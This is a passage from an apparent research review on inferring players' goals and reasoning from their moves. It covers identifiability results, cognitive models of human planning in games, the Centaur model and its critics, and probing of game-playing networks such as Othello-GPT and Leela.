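| Wants coins, avoids enemies | 1 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| Wants coins, ignores enemies | 0.5 | 0 | 73% | 62% |
| Ignores coins, enjoys fights | 0 | −1 | 73% | 73% |

The last column shows a second choice, between a guarded coin and an empty passage. This choice distinguishes the three players, so observing players in varied situations can resolve some of the ambiguity.

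### Caring a lot or choosing carefully

Other ambiguities remain however many choices the observer sees. A common model of imperfect choice, called Boltzmann rationality, is

P(a) ∝ exp( β R(a) )

The number β measures how reliably the player picks the better option for a given difference in reward. If a player picks A over B 73% of the time, β could be 1 and the difference in reward 1, since 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. But β could also be 10 and the difference 0.1, which would mean that the player cares less about which option they get but chooses more precisely. Only the product of the two numbers affects the choice, so observing a million more choices would give a more exact estimate of the product without separating them.

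This matters little if the aim is to learn goals, because multiplying all rewards by ten leaves their order unchanged. It matters more for process copying, because β is the only part of the model that describes how the player chooses. If the reward is known, β can be worked out. For example, if A wins 10 percentage points more often than B and the player cares only about winning, the reward difference is 0.1 and β must be 10.

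The formula also fits if β is −1 and the difference in reward is −1. These values describe a player who prefers B but tends to pick the option she likes less. The moves alone don't rule this out, though it sounds absurd.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general this problem is. It describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is any function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner therefore includes all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

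For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof uses a planner that produces the given policy whatever the reward is. More data doesn't help, because the result holds even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Here are four pairs that fit a chess player who usually plays well but sometimes blunders:

| Planner | Reward | The player this describes |
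|---|---|---|
| p, mostly rational with some human errors | R, for winning | Wants to win and makes mistakes |
| −p, which does for any reward what p would do for its opposite | −R, for losing | Wants to lose and is bad at it |
| Indifferent, always producing π | 0 | Wants nothing and moves by reflex |
| Greedy, taking whatever pays most immediately | 1 for each move π would make, 0 for all others | Wants to make exactly these moves, blunders included |

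All four predict the same move in every position. But an assistant that acted on the second row would help the player to lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a more natural example from poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and believe from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he is ahead. Her goals and her beliefs about Bob's hand are opposite in the two cases, but she makes the same call.

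### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

An obvious reply is that some of these explanations are contrived, and that an observer should prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue as follows:

1. Applying p to R produces the policy, and this takes only a short instruction. No pair that fits can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
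2. A few more instructions turn the policy into the indifferent pair or the greedy pair. These pairs are therefore about as short as any that fit.
3. Changing (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes two minus signs, so the pair that wants to lose is about as short as the one that wants to win.

These steps assume a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is distinctly longer than the contrived ones. Their main argument is that the intended pair has to specify which choices are mistakes and how bad each one is. People's judgements about this differ between cultures and can change with the order of the questions, so the policy alone cannot supply this information.

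The conjecture may be wrong. The shortest program for a player's moves might work by computing p(R), with the intended planner and goal inside it. The indifferent pair would then be that program plus a little extra code, making it slightly longer than the intended pair. But this requires the brain to keep its goals separate from the machinery that pursues them. The intended pair's advantage would also be tiny, since the pair whose goal is to lose would be only two minus signs longer.

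### What an observer may assume about people

The theorem has much less force if the observer may assume something about human minds. It allows any planner, including one that wins only by accident. Assuming that chess players mostly try to win and mostly prefer better moves to worse ones rules out all the contrived pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They point out that people routinely agree about what others want, and conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone.

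Cognitive scientists often describe such judgements with Bayes' rule, as *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) explains:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) · P(goal)

An adult playing chess against a child may leave her queen where the child can take it, either by mistake or because she is trying to lose. If 10% of adults in such games are trying to lose, and they do this in 60% of their games, while adults who are trying to win do it in 5%, the probability that she is trying to lose is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.045), or 57%. But if she is a beginner who would lose her queen this way in 40% of games even when trying to win, the probability is only 14%.

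The conclusion an observer draws from a player's moves depends heavily on how often the observer expects mistakes. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that modelling mistakes is the main difficulty in inferring goals. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete look-up table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, he says, there is no known general way to work out what the person wants. A perfectly accurate model of behaviour only allows an agent to imitate the person. To do better, the agent has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and fitting the data more closely does not reveal this. Christiano expects a model of human error to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour.

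He makes an exception for narrow domains, where people act roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is nearly right. A board game with an agreed aim is close to such a domain. In chess, an observer can treat winning as the reward and measure a mistake by how much it lowers the chance of winning.

But this does not reveal the player's reasoning. In the theorem, a planner is a function from rewards to policies, not a list of steps, so the full searcher and the one with the shortcut have the same planner. Even an observer who found the right planner and the right reward could not tell which search the player performed.

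### An attempt to learn people's biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a network could learn the model of errors. They simulated players moving around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some players planned perfectly, while others looked only a few steps ahead, misjudged the risk of slipping, or gave in to small rewards on the way to large ones. Each type also had a noisy version, making 12 types in all.

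The researchers trained a network to predict a player's policy from a grid and a reward. They could then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward until the predicted policy matched the player's actual policy. To get around the theorem, they assumed each player planned the same way on every grid. They also either gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids, or assumed players were close to optimal and first trained the network on a perfect player.

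They scored each method by how much of the available reward an agent would collect if it planned perfectly for the inferred reward:

| Method | Average over all players |
|---|---|
| Assume a perfect player | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from grids with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a perfect player | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

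Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the network planned imprecisely. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning algorithm, the score for perfect players rose from about 87% to 98.1%. They concluded that the imprecision hurt more than learning the biases helped. This is true for players without noise, including the biased ones, but the exact algorithm scored below 9% for some noisy players. Its average over all 12 player types was 71.9%, lower than that of either successful learning method.

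The method that almost completely failed to recover the rewards was the best at predicting moves. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards in place, and tested how well each method predicted the player's moves. For perfect players, the method without the near-optimal start predicted 72.4% of moves, and the same method with that start predicted 63.6%. The exact algorithm, which had recovered the rewards almost perfectly, predicted only 25.7%. These accuracies are partly misleading because the player often has several equally good moves from a square. But they show that a model can predict a player well, even in new surroundings, when its account of what the player wants is badly wrong.

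All of these players were simulated, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work on people. Human biases may sometimes make it easier to work out what a player wants. *Human irrationality* (Chan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a player near a hole with a prize on either side. A rational player walks away whatever the prizes are worth. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, which reveals which one she prefers.

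### More games and more opponents

The second choice in the coin example suggests watching the same player in many different games. This works well if the observer knows how the player plans. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts a proof that if actions have sufficiently different effects in the observed games, the inferred reward will carry over to new games, even if the observer cannot identify it completely. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that acts for a person in one task after another. The person shows the agent what to do each time it does worse than she would have, and the aim is to need few corrections. However, Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity can remain after any number of tasks, because −p and −R fit all of them.

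Opponents need to vary as well. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player who responds to another player's strategy. If the recordings contain only one fixed pair of strategies, they can fail to identify the responder's reward, even when the observer only needs a reward that leads to roughly the same responses. An observer who sees a chess player face only one predictable opponent may therefore learn little about how she would play against anyone else.

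Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which rewards an observer cannot tell apart under three standard models of behaviour: perfect play, Boltzmann rationality and causal maximum entropy. Their analysis also covers rewards that depend on how an action turns out, which much of the earlier work did not.

Two players in a dice game might have different reasons for attacking. One enjoys it and gets a reward of 1 from every attack. The other gets a reward of 2 from a successful attack and nothing from a failed one. If half of all attacks succeed, both expect 1 from each attack and make the same choices. If the dice are loaded so that 90% of attacks succeed, the second player expects 1.8. The first player would then accept a guaranteed reward of 1.5 instead of an attack, and the second would refuse it. An observer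 who had only seen games with fair dice could not have predicted this difference.

Skalse and Abate also ask how wrong a model of behaviour can be before it leads to wrong conclusions about the reward. Real people never fit such a model exactly. For instance, most models assume that people discount future rewards at a constant rate, but experiments suggest otherwise. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that wrong models can produce large errors, and that a wrong assumption about which options a person was choosing among can be catastrophic. If a chess player overlooks a checkmate, an observer who assumes she considered every legal move would have to conclude that she did not much want to win.

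Sometimes the moves determine the reward, but no practical program can find it. *IRL is hard* describes a game built on public-key cryptography, in which the observer has to learn one yes-or-no fact about the player's goals. Working it out from the player's moves would be as impractical as breaking the encryption.

### What moves can settle

A player's moves are most useful for ruling out explanations of how she thinks. If she regularly finds combinations whose benefit appears only on the fourth move, even in positions unlike any she has seen, she is not just searching two moves ahead. An observer who also knows that she is trying to win can tell from her moves how reliably she picks the better option and in which kinds of position she goes wrong.

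Beliefs are harder to infer. A player who avoids a corridor may think there is a trap in it, or may not want what is at the end. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis of ambiguous rewards to an agent's whole model of the world. It works out which actions the agent might take in a new situation under any such model that fits its past behaviour. A game designer can narrow the possibilities by telling the player that the corridor is safe and seeing whether she goes in.

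Moves cannot show which alternatives a player considered and rejected, or in what order. To learn that, researchers need evidence from before the player moves, such as thinking times, eye movements and spoken thoughts.

If the player is a program, researchers can also examine how it works inside. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are above one half. The other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are below one half. Anyone who reads the code can see which Alice is trying to win money, if the variables mean what their names suggest. A neural network has no named variables, so researchers first have to find out what its internal activity represents.

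## What do measurements of people show about how they think while playing?

To copy how people think, an agent would have to match what they do before they move. Psychologists have studied this in chess players since the 1940s, when Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing moves in unfamiliar positions. Grandmasters chose better moves than weaker experts, but they did not consider many more lines of play or look much further ahead. The clearest difference was in memory. After seeing a position from a real game for a few seconds, the strongest players could put nearly every piece back in place, while weaker players forgot or misplaced many.

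In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the memory test with one master, one intermediate player and one beginner. After five seconds, the master replaced about 16 of some 25 pieces, the intermediate player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, so he did not simply have a better memory. They proposed that experts recognise familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and that a chunk can bring a good move to mind. On this account, experts differ from weaker players mainly in which moves they think of, not in how far they calculate.

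Later work revised both findings. Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled the memory studies in 1996 and found that masters also remember random positions slightly better than weaker players, probably because a few familiar groups of pieces appear by chance. This small correction fits the theory. De Groot's finding about search has held up less well. He had mostly compared very strong players with strong ones, and later studies, including one by Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet in 2004, found that skilled players search more and deeper.

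The question is hard to settle with chess because researchers have struggled to build models of thinking that accurately predict an individual player's moves. They have relied instead on experiments or on players' own accounts, which may leave out steps.

### A model of four-in-a-row

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler game to measure search more precisely. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row in any direction wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, so nobody can memorise it, but a few patterns capture most of what matters in a position.

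Their model judges a position by counting these patterns: two adjacent pieces, two pieces with a gap, three in a row and four in a row. The first three count only if there is still room to complete the four. For the player about to move, the value is

V = C · ∑ᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(own) − ∑ᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(opponent) + centre + noise

Here nᵢ is how often pattern i appears, wᵢ is its weight, and the centre term favours pieces near the middle of the board. C adjusts for whose turn it is. Suppose three in a row has a weight of 4, C is 1.5, and each player has one such row. Ignoring the last two terms, the value is 1.5 × 4 − 4 = 2, which favours the player about to move because they can win at once.

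The model then searches:

1. It overlooks each pattern on the board with a fixed probability. An overlooked pattern stays invisible for the whole search.
2. It scores the position after every legal move and discards moves that score too far below the best one.
3. It follows the line of play that currently looks best for both players, scores the possible moves at the end of that line, and again discards the poor ones.
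4. It passes the new scores back to the earlier moves, assuming that each player will choose what is best for them.
5. It stops with a fixed probability, or else returns to step 3.
6. It plays the move with the highest score.

The model explores the highest-scoring move first, a procedure computer scientists call best-first search. If two moves score 2.3 and 1.8, for example, it starts with the first. If it then finds a reply that lowers that move's value to 0.3, it switches to the second. Occasionally, it skips this search and moves at random.

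The first two steps produce blunders that look human. If the model misses an important pattern, it may discard a winning move before examining it. Van Opheusden and colleagues interpret these misses as lapses of attention.

### Fitting the model to moves and checking it against other evidence

The model has ten adjustable numbers, including the weights, the discarding threshold and the chance of stopping. The size of the noise is not one of them, because doubling the noise, the weights and the threshold together would produce the same moves. Moves alone therefore cannot distinguish large weights from low noise, just as they cannot distinguish caring a lot from choosing carefully.

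Because the model is partly random, there is no simple formula for the probability that it plays a given move. The researchers therefore run it on a position until it plays the move that the person played. If this takes K runs, their estimate of the log-probability is

−(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1))

The estimate is 0 if the first run matches and −1.83 if the fourth is the first to match. Each estimate is rough, but the estimates are exactly right on average. A search program then looks for the ten numbers that make the player's moves most probable.

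Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to each of 40 people who played one another without time limits. It predicted 40.8% of the moves left out of the fitting. They also tried 22 alternative models, and found that good predictions required the pattern-based judgement, the search and the lapses of attention. Thirty observers who knew the game then each watched 180 clips of people and of the model, and told them apart 55.4% of the time. With that many clips, even such a small difference from guessing is unlikely to be chance.

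The most useful checks use evidence other than moves. The model's parameters were estimated from moves alone, and its search stopped once further thought was unlikely to change the decision. This search predicted how long people took with an average correlation of 0.35, which accounts for only about 12% of the variation. Allie predicted thinking times much more closely, but it had been trained on them.

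In another experiment, ten people played while a camera tracked their eyes. The squares the model visited in its search correlated with the squares people looked at, at 0.54 on average. Any sensible model would show some correlation, since a program's search and a person's gaze both tend to cover squares near the current play. But the match also depended on lines in the search that sometimes ran up to seven moves deep, which is harder to explain if people only react to patterns.

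### What changes with practice

Thirty people then played the game in five sessions, and their Elo ratings rose by about 90 points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. The players' judgement of which patterns were valuable got slightly worse, which lowered their ratings by about 7 points. Among 1,000 people who played a mobile version of the game at home, planning and attention also improved with experience. Their judgement of patterns improved too, perhaps because it had started worse.

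These results suggest that players improve through search rather than pattern recognition, but the two may be linked. In a memory test like Chase and Simon's, people who had practised were better at reconstructing the patterns that the model uses. Van Opheusden and colleagues propose that players who take in a position faster can examine more continuations in the same time.

The finding that planning deepens with practice is more trustworthy than the estimates of its depth. The model fits people best with a depth of 4 to 6 moves, which is more than players report or earlier studies found. This is partly because the model stops at random, so it often keeps searching after the choice of move is effectively settled. With a more sensible stopping rule, the estimated depths are lower but still increase with practice.

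When van Opheusden and colleagues gave people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, estimated planning depth rose with the time allowed, as it should if it measures how much people compute. But people did not play better with more time. According to the model, they overlooked more patterns with 20 seconds, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra search. It is odd that people would pay less attention when they have more time, so the lapses the model estimates may reflect some other change.

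How far ahead people plan also varies with the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's first plans with those of programs that looked between one and eight steps ahead. In each group of problems, people best matched the program that looked just far enough ahead to solve them. An agent that always searched to the same depth would therefore copy people poorly, even if that depth matched the human average.

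People also have habits that limit what they search for. In *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, participants looked for winning moves on a practice board, where they could try out sequences before choosing. This let the researchers see much of the search, although moving real pieces may change how people think. Participants tended to follow up the winning chances their own last move created, which made them miss their opponent's wins. In these endgames, the habit still worked better than the other strategies the researchers compared.

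### What a neural network found that the model had missed

A model that predicts 41% of moves gets most of them wrong, partly because people are unpredictable and partly because the model has faults. To separate these causes, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma trained neural networks on nearly 11 million games from the mobile version (*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, 2023). The networks received only the positions of the pieces and learned to predict the player's next move. The researchers enlarged the networks until their predictions stopped improving, then used the best one to estimate how predictable people are.

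| | Moves predicted | Average loss per move |
|---|---|---|
| Model of planning | 34.9% | 2.17 |
| Best network | 41.7% | 1.87 |

A loss of 2.17 corresponds to choosing among about nine equally likely moves, and a loss of 1.87 to between six and seven. The model did worse here than in the laboratory partly because it used one set of parameters for more than a million players.

Kuperwajs and colleagues then looked for positions where the model's probabilities differed most from the network's. Comparing the model directly with people had been less informative, because most positions occur only once and many of the mismatches were simply human slips. The comparison with the network suggested three changes:

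- People often open in a corner, especially the upper left, for no strategic reason. Adding this habit improved the predictions slightly.
- The model often ignored an immediate threat because it preferred an attacking move elsewhere. It discarded the defensive move early, so the search never examined it. Adding a weight for immediate threats helped most.
- People sometimes seemed to build or block rows that had no room left to become four. Adding these rows brought no further improvement.

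The second change is the most revealing, because judging positions, discarding moves and searching each seemed reasonable alone but together produced a mistake that people do not regularly make. Kuperwajs and colleagues doubt they could have found this mistake without the network. Even so, adding the weight closed only about a tenth of the gap in loss.

For process copying, the model is a better starting point than the network. Each part of the model is a claim about the player, and researchers can remove a part and see what happens. The network doesn't show how far anyone plans, but it predicts better than the model, which shows that the model's explanation is incomplete. The network is therefore a good way to find the model's mistakes.

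### Playing a game for the first time

People who have never played a game may think about it quite differently. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, invented 121 variations on noughts and crosses with different boards and rules. They proposed that newcomers look only one move ahead. Their model scores each move by how much it would advance the player's own row and block the opponent's, then chooses at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely.

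In one experiment, 302 people played some of these games once each. The one-step model typically assigned their moves about 1.7 times the probability that a deeper model, based on van Opheusden and colleagues' work, did. It was the best of three models in 37 of the 41 games. It did worse in noughts and crosses, which people already knew, and in games where completing a row loses. Late in a game, when fewer moves remain, deeper models did about as well.

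These results seem to conflict with the estimate that people in the four-in-a-row experiments planned around five moves ahead even in their first session. Those people had time to practise within the session, and random stopping inflates the estimate. The deeper model used by Collins and colleagues also judged positions differently, so depth alone doesn't explain its poor fit. But both studies suggest that an agent meant to copy human thinking should change how it searches as it gains experience.

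Collins and colleagues also asked people to judge games before playing them. A model that simulates about six quick games predicted people's judgments of who would win about as well as half of the participants' answers predicted the other half's. When offered a draw, people were sometimes willing to play on from a slightly worse position if the game seemed fun, so an agent that only tries to win would not copy this part of how people decide.

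### Thinking time and gaze

If people search selectively, they also have to decide when searching is worth the effort. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Evan Russek and colleagues (2022) used a chess engine to estimate how much the choice of move in each position would improve with further search. People, especially strong players, thought longer in positions where further search would help more. So people must have some sense of whether thinking will help before they do it.

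Gaze shows what information a player takes in. The Atari-HEAD dataset (Ruohan Zhang and colleagues, 2020) combines 117 hours of play across 20 Atari games with recordings of the players' eye movements. The games advanced only when the player acted, which removed the delay between seeing something and responding to it but also made the play less natural, because players were under no time pressure.

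Zhang and colleagues trained one network to predict where a person would look and used its predictions to guide a second network that imitated the person's actions. The agent's game scores rose by 115% on average, which agrees with the later gaze experiments described above. But a higher score doesn't show that the agent thinks more like the player. Someone staring at a ghost in a maze may be planning to avoid it or to chase it.

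### Learning the rules of a new video game

A newcomer to a video game also has to find out what the objects do. Pedro Tsividis and colleagues (2021) proposed that people build a theory of the game, much as a scientist would. Their program, EMPA, keeps a set of possible rules about which objects move, what happens when two of them touch, and how the player wins. It seeks out events that would show which rules are right, then uses the rules to plan. If touching one blue square kills the player, the program can infer that all blue squares are dangerous without testing the others.

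Across 90 simple Atari-style games, EMPA learned about as quickly as people did, within minutes, and explored in similar ways. This is good evidence that a theory of this kind is sufficient for human-like learning. But EMPA received a list of objects instead of raw pixels, and its designers chose which kinds of rules it could consider.

Brain scans add some support. Momchil Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023) scanned people while they learned such games, and compared the activity with EMPA's changing theory. They found signs of the theory in the prefrontal cortex, and signs of changes to it both there and in visual areas. EMPA's theory changed at the same moments as measurable events in the players' brains, but this correlation does not prove that the brain stores rules in EMPA's form.

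People also bring knowledge from outside the game. When Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) redrew a platform game so that ladders and spikes no longer looked like ladders and spikes, players took far longer to finish it. The computer scientist Julian Togelius and colleagues argue that such experience explains why people learn new games quickly, Popular Science reports in *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. They cite a curiosity-driven reinforcement learning agent that needed about four million key presses, or 37 hours of play, to finish a game, whereas people usually work out even new mechanics in under 10 hours. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the first is the time to finish a game and the second is the time to learn mechanics.

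This matters for behavioural cloning because developers often record experienced players, who have already worked out how the game works. The recordings therefore contain few of the experiments the players used to learn the rules.

### Centaur

Each of these models covers one kind of task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover many with a single network, Centaur. They further trained a version of the language model Llama on 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Most of the experiments concerned learning and decisions, such as choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The training adjusted only a small set of added weights, and only the people's responses counted towards the loss.

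Centaur predicted the responses of people held out of training better than existing psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average loss per response was 0.44, against 0.56 for those models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur therefore typically gave the actual response a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% and 56%. The comparison somewhat favours Centaur because it uses everything the person has done so far in the session, while each psychological model used the same settings for everyone.

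Centaur also predicted behaviour in new experiments. One replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, another offered three options instead of two, and the last tested logical reasoning, which the training data had excluded. Centaur's loss was lower than Llama's in all three. Binz and colleagues also had Centaur simulate whole sessions of a task that separates planning from habit, basing each choice on its own earlier ones. Some simulated people planned, some relied on habit and others did both, as real people do.

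Centaur was also tested on brain scans and response times that it had not trained on. Its internal activity predicted the brain scans of people doing the same task better than Llama's did. Its uncertainty predicted how long people took to respond, and a statistical model that also allowed for differences between experiments or people explained 87% of the variation. The corresponding figure for the psychological models was 77%, so the gain from Centaur was 10 percentage points. Centaur itself does not take longer over a difficult choice between two buttons.

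### Does Centaur do the task or continue the pattern?

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), a critique, tests whether Centaur needs to know what the task is, using four tasks that it had predicted especially well. Centaur still outperformed the psychological models on all four when the researchers removed the instructions, and again when they replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur still outperformed them on two.

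The last result is the most damaging because it suggests that Centaur can predict much of what people do from patterns in their earlier responses, much as some game agents predict the next action from the previous one. The "J" test is less convincing because the text still described a person who did not always answer "J", so a good predictor could reasonably predict that the person would keep ignoring the instruction. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original text, so it does use some of the information in that text.

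*Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) calls the collection of experiments valuable but objects more broadly that Centaur lacks the basic limits of a human mind and behaves implausibly when an experiment is changed in simple ways. The paper argues that even if Centaur passed such tests, it would not be clear what anyone had learned about people.

Two follow-ups from 2026 continue the criticism. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions the inference that a model that matches human behaviour also shares the mechanisms behind it. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes that Centaur is a general model. It describes each experiment as a loop in which the network reads a text, adds a response and reads the longer text. Binz and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Their format excludes experiments that cannot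 be expressed in words, which would rule out most video games.

Centaur's developers respond to the criticism that prediction is not explanation by using Centaur as Kuperwajs and colleagues used their network. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The developers gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, another language model, which generated the rule that people choose the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule fitted people's choices better than the original study's explanations had, but not as well as Centaur did.

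Binz and colleagues found that in each choice only Centaur had predicted, the person had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. They changed the rule so that people weigh both considerations at once, and it then fitted as well as Centaur on a score that also penalises complexity (71.7 against 72.5, where lower is better). The new rule is a short formula that psychologists can test in further experiments. Binz and colleagues say the next step is to turn Centaur itself into a theory of human thinking, and they suggest looking inside the network for ideas about how people process information.

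## What do networks trained on human games compute inside?

When a network processes a chess position, each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the last list gives the probability of each move. The numbers in between are the network's internal activity. They aren't labeled, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small classifier that tests whether a network's internal activity carries a given piece of information. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activity in layer 6 shows that the queen is under attack. She runs the network on thousands of positions, records the activity h in that layer, and labels each position according to the rules of chess. She then trains a probe to predict the labels from the activity. The simplest kind is linear:

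p(queen attacked) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training the probe changes only w and b, not the network. If the activity consisted of two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe had weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and b = −1, the sum w · h + b would be 1.5 and the probability would be 82%. After training, the researcher tests the probe on new positions.

A probe can score well without revealing much about the network. Some facts are easy to guess, and the probe may compute much of the answer itself, so researchers train a second probe on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the two scores. The network may also never use the information the probe finds, as Ku and colleagues warn. For example, its activity may encode the number of pieces on the board simply because the input does.

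An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher might subtract a multiple of w from h, so that the probe classifies the queen as safe, and then run the rest of the network with the changed h. If the network no longer moves the queen out of danger, the information contributed to that choice.

### A board built from a list of moves

Maia receives the board as its input. Networks that receive only a list of moves, as Allie does, have to infer where the pieces are. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) studied this with Othello-GPT, a small language model trained to continue lists of moves in Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board and flip their opponent's. The network received no rules and no picture of the board, but probes could read the position of the discs from its activity with high accuracy. When the researchers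 edited the activity to change a disc, the network produced moves that were legal on the edited board.

This network trained on 16 million games that a program generated by choosing legal moves at random, not on human games, according to *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024). The same techniques gave poor results on a second network, which trained on 132,921 games between people.

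Linear probes also worked poorly on Othello-GPT at first. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. If one number in the network's activity is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", a black disc makes it +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's, so no fixed weight on that number can pick out black discs. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" succeeded, so a failed probe is poor evidence that information is missing.

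Karvonen suspected that the human Othello games had been too few. He trained a language model to predict the text of 16 million human chess games from Lichess, one character at a time. The larger of his two versions, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated roughly 1300. In a sample of 100 of its games, none still matched a training game by the tenth turn, so it wasn't replaying memorized games.

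His linear probes classified each square as empty or as one of the 12 kinds of piece. They were right for 99.6% of squares in new games, compared with 74.7% for probes of a network with random weights. That baseline is probably high because many squares are empty or keep the same piece for much of the game.

Karvonen then picked a piece that the network was about to move and erased it from the network's activity by subtracting the probe's weights for that piece on that square. The text of the game stayed the same. He checked the network's next moves against two boards:

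| | Legal on the real board | Legal on the board without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| Network before the edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Network after the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

Before the edit, the network often moved the piece that was missing from the second board. Afterwards, most of its moves were legal on that board, although the piece was still in play according to the text.

### One board or many local rules?

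These results don't prove that the network holds a single model of the board. It may have many local rules that each establish one fact, such as "there is a pawn on e4 if the text contains e4 and nothing has captured there since". *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) cites research showing that networks can do arithmetic with rules of thumb instead of a general method. In Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues found hints of separate mechanisms for predicting legal moves near the end of the game.

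Karvonen's results are compatible with this view. If the probe's errors were independent, an accuracy of 99.6% per square would put all 64 squares right in only 77% of positions. The true share is probably higher because errors tend to cluster, and some errors may come from the probe rather than the network. The edits also had side effects, as erasing one pawn made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output.

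The table contains evidence that the edit did more than stop the network from moving the erased piece, though that alone could produce a fairly good result in the editing test. After the edit, 14.6% of the network's moves were illegal on the real board, but only 8.0% were illegal on the board without the piece, so at least 6.6% were legal only because the piece was gone. Karvonen gives the example of a queen moving to the square where the erased pawn had stood. For this to happen, information about the pawn has to reach the part of the network that chooses queen moves.

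In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found similar results in a wider range of networks. They trained seven language models to predict Othello moves and matched the models' activity to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples. The models had also learned very similar board features.

The two views may be largely compatible, since many local rules could together fill in one shared record of the board that the rest of the network uses. The evidence for a shared record is fairly good, but much less is known about how the network fills it in. People can see the board and don't have to reconstruct it, so tracking the pieces is not the most important way for a network to resemble them.

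### Looking ahead without a search program

A player who calculates has to keep track of possible future moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of this in Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines. They studied only its policy network, which processes the position once and has a rating above 2600 on Lichess without search. The network has a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change its activity at one square without changing the others.

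In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching:

1. They started with 900,000 puzzles and removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, as well as those that Leela itself got wrong. About 22,500 remained.
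2. They made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network.
3. They ran Leela on both positions and copied its activity at one square, in one layer, from the changed position into the run on the original.
4. They measured how much less likely Leela became to play the right first move.

Copying the activity at the square where the follow-up move would land, such as h4, had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it reduced the log-odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle, the largest effect averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

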